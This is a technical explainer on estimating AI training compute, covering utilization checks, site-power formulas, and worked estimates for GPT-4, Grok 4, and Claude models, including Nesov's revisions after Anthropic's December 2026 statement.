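Eight of the twelve estimates are within Epoch AI's factor of 1.7, and eleven are within a factor of three. The sample favours open and well-documented models, so these shares shouldn't be taken as error rates for AI models in general. Of the four estimates outside the factor of 1.7, Beam's is off because of inefficient running and lost time. For the other three, the hours and the count may not describe the same work.

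### What to conclude from implied utilization

An analyst should calculate the result using the dense 16-bit peak, active parameters and all the tokens the model processed, including repeats. The conclusion then depends on its value.

**An implied utilization above 60% probably means an input is wrong.** The highest MFU among the large runs and system tests described here is about 56%. Utilization above 100% is impossible, so if the peak is right, either the count is too high or the hours are incomplete. The most likely errors are using total parameters instead of active ones, including hours for only one training stage, and using a peak for the wrong unit or number format. However, a run that does most of its arithmetic in 8-bit or 4-bit formats can legitimately exceed 60% of the 16-bit peak.

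The two methods give different results for Google's LaMDA. *LaMDA* (2022) multiplies 1,024 TPU v3 chips by 57.7 days, a peak of 123 TFLOP/s and a utilization of 56.5% to get 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 137 billion parameters and 674 billion tokens, which give 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP. To reach the higher figure in 57.7 days, the chips would have had to average 88% of their peak. At the stated utilization, they could have processed only about 430 billion tokens, so either the token count is too high or the 57.7 days leave out part of the training. If the 56.5% includes recomputation, the discrepancy is even larger.

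In a case like this, neither estimate deserves much trust until the analyst finds the error. If the analyst can't find it, reporting both estimates is better than averaging them, for the same reason as when the number format is unknown.

If the implied utilization is between 20% and 50%, the inputs are consistent, and the count is the better estimate because it needs no assumed utilization. For a large model with long sequences, adding the attention operations can improve the count by about 10%.

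An estimate can pass this check and still contain a mistake. If true utilization is 40%, accidentally halving the hardware's peak throughput gives an implausible 80%, but doubling it gives 20%, which still looks acceptable. The check is therefore better at detecting errors that raise implied utilization than errors that lower it. For example, the 27% figure for Llama 3.1, which mistakenly uses the GPU-hours for all three models, would pass.

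A result just outside this range is a reason to check what the hours include. Between 50% and 60% is plausible for a well-tuned run whose hours exclude downtime, and between 15% and 20% is plausible for a mixture-of-experts model or a run that lost a lot of time.

**If the implied utilization is under 15%, the reported GPU-hours probably include more than the training run being counted.** They may include experiments, abandoned runs or other models, as seems likely for ImageGPT. The count from model size and data can also be too low. For example, if the model went through the dataset four times but the count uses the dataset size as the number of training tokens, a true utilization of 40% will appear to be 10%. Utilization can also appear too low if the hardware's peak performance figure assumes sparsity or is for the wrong number format.

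If the parameters and tokens processed are well documented, the count is still the better estimate of the final run's compute. GPU-hours are more useful for estimating the cost of the whole project. If the token total is doubtful, the hardware-based estimate may be better, provided the developer states which work the hours cover.

A very low utilization is sometimes correct. Reflection's own records explain Beam's 12%, which looks like an accounting error. Without those records, an outsider comparing Beam's hours with its token count couldn't have told whether the run was inefficient or one of the numbers was wrong.

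## Estimating runs whose developers disclose little

Reflection published enough about Beam for outsiders to check its compute in two ways, but the developers of the most capable models usually keep their chip-hours, parameter counts and token totals secret for competitive reasons. For those models, outsiders have to start from something they can observe, such as a data centre's power supply, a chip order or a company's spending, and estimate what share of it went to a single training run.

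### From a site to a run

Starting from a site's power, the hardware formula becomes:

C = (W / w) × s × T × P × U

W is the site's power capacity and w is the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and cooling, so W / w is the number of chips on the site. s is the share of those chips used for the run. T, P and U are still the duration, peak throughput and utilization. Each factor needs its own evidence.

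Estimating the number of chips from a site's power capacity is fairly reliable. For its database, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 (in 2025) for cooling and other losses, so a 700-watt H100 needs 1,376 watts. In its analysis of xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI used factors of 2.03 and 1.2, which give 1,705 watts per H100. A 300 MW site would hold 218,000 H100s using the database factors and 176,000 using the Grok 4 factors.

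Both rules describe peak power. The Grok 4 analysis puts average power during training at about three quarters of the peak, so dividing a site's capacity by average power per chip would give about a third too many chips. If the stated capacity covers only the computing equipment, the analyst should leave out the factor for cooling.

Chip orders are weaker evidence, because installation takes months and many owners rent their chips to others. The date of the chip count also matters, because developers use the compute months before a release. For a model released in April 2026, the relevant chips are those the developer had in late 2025. For the same reason, when Epoch AI compares R&D spending with training runs, it matches each period's spending to the models released one quarter later.

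A company's spending gives a rough estimate of its total compute but is little help in estimating any one run. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak. At $2 per hour, close to the price Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, that run would cost $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. A run ten times as large would cost $1.4 billion, or 14%, so Anthropic could have afforded either.

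The remaining factor, s, is the share of chips used for one run, and it has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers use, but each total combines research, training and serving models to users. It also estimates that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. This is one of the few published figures for a leading developer, but it covers all the models released that year together.

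Duration is easier to bound. DeepSeek-V3's published GPU-hours come to 54 days of pre-training, and Apertus took about 90 days. The 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would take at least 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. Outside analysts often assume three months, which is at the long end of these examples but reasonable for a larger run. The number format is usually unknown, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles peak throughput compared with 16-bit on most recent chips. Analysts have to estimate utilization as a range based on comparable runs.

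### GPT-4: reports about the run itself

OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4, its 2023 flagship model. Secondhand reports from that year describe about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at a utilization of 32% to 36%. With the middle of each range and the A100's 16-bit peak, the calculation is:

- 25,000 A100s × 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 2.05 × 10¹¹ A100-seconds
- 2.05 × 10¹¹ A100-seconds × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed
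- 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on hardware and duration. Epoch AI didn't have to infer what share of OpenAI's chips the run used, which is the hardest step in such estimates, because the reports describe the chips used for the run itself.

The reported ranges for duration and utilization are narrow, so the total varies only from 1.9 × 10²⁵ with the lowest values of both to 2.4 × 10²⁵ with the highest. The main uncertainty is whether the reports are right, and calculating from their numbers can't settle that. Epoch AI's documentation therefore classes the estimate as "Speculative", though its list of large models uses the milder label "Low-precision".

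Inflection AI's statements offer a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inflection reported that it trained Inflection-2 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and later that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's estimate would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Inflection-2, which was a weaker model. If Inflection-2.5 instead used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. The two figures for GPT-4 are within 20% of each other, which is good agreement for numbers this uncertain, but Inflection may have relied on the same secondhand reports.

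### Grok 4: a publicly known cluster

xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. Colossus was unusually visible. xAI announced its size, and Musk spoke publicly about the training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips for 102 days or 200,000 for 51.

Epoch AI estimated this figure from xAI's disclosures about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up the training, rather than from a record of Grok 4's own hours. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that the estimates of both the hours and the FLOP are significantly uncertain.

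Epoch AI also estimates that the training used 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million. It got the same cost using rental prices as it did using the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. Both methods start from the same 246 million GPU-hours, so their agreement supports the prices but doesn't test that total.

Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing that by the GPU-hours gives 565 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak or 29% of its 8-bit peak. A 16-bit utilization of 57% would be slightly above MegaScale's 55%, the highest published MFU among the large 16-bit runs and tests. So either xAI did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, the run was exceptionally efficient, or the estimate of compute or GPU-hours is off. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same GPU-hours give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

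Reinforcement learning could lower the total further. During much of that stage, the model generates its own attempts a few tokens at a time, which uses the tensor cores less fully than pre-training does. Some outside analysts put its utilization at a quarter to a third of the pre-training level. If half of Grok 4's hours went to reinforcement learning at that rate and the rest ran at 40%, the total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. An analyst who knows the cluster and has a good estimate of the hours still needs to know how the developer divided them between stages.

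### Claude models before 2026

The training compute of Anthropic's Claude models is harder to estimate from a data center site, because the company rents computing power from several providers. Epoch AI mostly used other evidence for its list of large models.

| Model | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Benchmark scores |
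| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Assumed growth from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Comparison with other models |

The benchmark method estimates a new model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models with known compute. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew but had left out of the fit. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method also overestimates compute for any model trained more efficiently than those used to fit the curve.

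The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts from a correction Anthropic made in 2025. After the writer Ethan Mollick published an article about the model, Anthropic told Mollick that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the correction on a blog.

A cost can be converted into compute the same way as a company's spending. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of the 16-bit peak, $20 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $50 million buys 3.6 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's range is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, so its upper end just reaches the level Anthropic had ruled out.

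### Two estimates for 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. A comment on the forum LessWrong put Mythos and an unreleased OpenAI model, codenamed Spud, at about 10²⁷ FLOP each. The commenter worked down from company-wide power:

| Premise | Value | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's power in late 2025 | 1–2 GW | Outside estimates, covering research, training and users |
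| Power used for the run | 300 MW | Assumed share of 15–30% |
| Chips | 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 | Power per chip |
| Peak throughput per H100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Data sheet, if the run used 8-bit arithmetic |
| Duration | Three months | Assumption |
| Utilization | 40% | Assumption |

Multiplying 200,000 chips by 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 7.9 million seconds and 0.4 gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The choice of chip makes little difference, because 300,000 Trainium 2s have almost the same total peak FLOP/s. The commenter also argued that these models were probably the first large enough to make good use of so much compute, with up to 1.2 trillion active parameters. The commenter derived that parameter count from the assumed compute, so it isn't independent evidence.

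Vladimir Nesov, who often posts such estimates on LessWrong, gave a smaller figure for Anthropic's next tier of models. Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 series started from a pre-training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s.

A public statement gave the chip count some support. In December 2024, Anthropic wrote that a planned cluster, Rainier, would have five times the computing power used to train its leading models at the time. Nesov took Rainier to mean 400,000 Trainium 2 chips, which have about the same 8-bit computing power as 250,000 H100s. A fifth of that is 50,000 H100s. But Anthropic didn't name the models, and since Opus 4 came out five months later, the statement may have referred to its predecessors.

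The case for 8-bit arithmetic was more indirect. Nvidia designed its Rubin chips with a peak 8-bit speed 4.4 times their peak 16-bit speed, instead of the usual two times, and Nesov inferred from this that leading developers had moved to 8-bit pre-training. Rubin's design may show what Nvidia expects its customers to want, but it is poor evidence of whether a run on older chips used 8-bit arithmetic.

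### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report of the statement by the Chinese technology site IT之家, most Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some had used much less.

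The statement accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In it, Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also argued that algorithms had improved so quickly that training compute had become a much poorer guide to capability than loss.

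The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* McCandlish's later clarification that the figures include post-training. This matters because a limit on pre-training alone would have left room for a large amount of reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has a policy interest in the subject. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the compute threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and examples of powerful models below the higher threshold support its case. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively and said a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The claim still gives only an upper limit and omits the chip-hours or token counts needed to check it.

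### How the Opus estimate could have been wrong

If the later Opus 4 models are among those below 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov now thinks likely, the original estimate was too high by a factor of at least three. We can't tell from the statement which premise was wrong, but the table shows how much each premise would have to change if all the others were right.

| Premise | Original value | Value needed for less than 10²⁶ FLOP |
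|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 H100s | Under 16,000 |
| Duration | Three months | Under 29 days |
| Utilization | 40% | Under 13% |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit isn't enough on its own (1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |

A utilization under 13% would be about as low as Beam's average over its whole pre-training period, which included long outages. It is possible but unlikely for an experienced developer. A smaller cluster, a shorter run, or a combination of smaller errors is more plausible.

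Nesov chose a combination. In a reply to backslashN the next day, Nesov halved the chip count to about 25,000 H100s and switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the peak. With the duration and training utilization unchanged, the estimate becomes:

25,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 = 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Nesov also revised the model's likely size, from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion, and the number of training tokens per active parameter from 120 to 60. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token then gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 3.0 × 10²⁶ before. The two methods agree both times because Nesov chose the model's size to fit the compute.

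Nesov lowered the utilization figure for serving the model to users, not the one for training it. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so at the original utilization of 60% to 70%, Anthropic's profit margins would have been higher than Nesov considered realistic. Lowering utilization to about 40% brought them back down. Profit margins are therefore a second, loose constraint on the model's size, since an analyst can satisfy it by changing either the size or the utilization.

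Nesov made these revisions by looking for plausible values that would fit the new limit, without relying on new evidence about Anthropic's chips or number format. Other combinations would fit equally well. For example, 50,000 H100s running in 16-bit arithmetic for 45 days also come to 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What the statement leaves open

The statement covers "most" of the year's Claude models, so it doesn't contradict the estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 may have too.

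Doubts about the Opus 4 estimate also make the Mythos estimate less convincing, because it uses the same reasoning. It assumes a share of the company's chips, 8-bit arithmetic, three months of training and 40% utilization. If the assumptions were wrong for one Anthropic model, they could well be wrong for another. Halving the chips and switching to 16-bit arithmetic would reduce the Mythos estimate from 1.3 × 10²⁷ to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the value Nesov now uses as an illustration for Fable 5. Nesov cut a forecast for Anthropic's next, larger model by the same factor of four, from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

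Anthropic also hasn't said how it counts compute for models that share earlier training. Developers often continue training an existing model. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss figure is 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that all three came from one pre-training run. If a release builds on an older model, its total could include that model's compute or only the additional training, and the first total could be above 10²⁶ FLOP while the second is below it.

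The same question applies when a larger model's outputs are used to train another model. Nesov suspects that some Opus models were trained partly on Mythos outputs. Anthropic's totals may not include the compute used to generate those outputs, although the European Commission's cumulative count would include it if the outputs served as private synthetic training data.

### Which premise carries most of the error

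The next table is for an analyst who knows a leading developer's total power in late 2025 but nothing about the training run. The range for the chips used goes from Nesov's revised guess for Opus to the LessWrong figure for Mythos. Both are guesses, so the true range could be wider.

| Premise | Plausible range | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| Power per H100 | 1.4–1.7 kW | 1.1 |
| Chips used for the run | 25,000–200,000 H100s | 2.8 |
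| Duration | 54–100 days | 1.4 |
| Utilization | 15–50% | 1.8 |

If the number format is known and these uncertainties are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. Learning the exact number of chips used for the run would reduce that factor to 2.0, while learning the exact utilization would reduce it only to 3.0. If the format is unknown, there are also two possible estimates to choose between, which differ by a factor of two.

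The share of chips used for one run is therefore the largest source of error, ahead of utilization. When a developer publishes accelerator-hours, utilization is often the only missing factor. GPT-4 and Grok 4 are easier cases because reports or the developer's statements narrowed down the number of chips used for training. For Claude, outsiders had to guess that number from the whole company's resources.

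A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the share of its compute that goes to each final run. Anthropic's proposal to publish compute allocations would help if the categories separated final runs from experiments.

Without such figures, a company's total resources will probably become less useful for estimating its individual runs. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to You, yet Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. The rest of its compute can go to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A site's capacity still limits the compute of any run there, but the largest runs may use far less.
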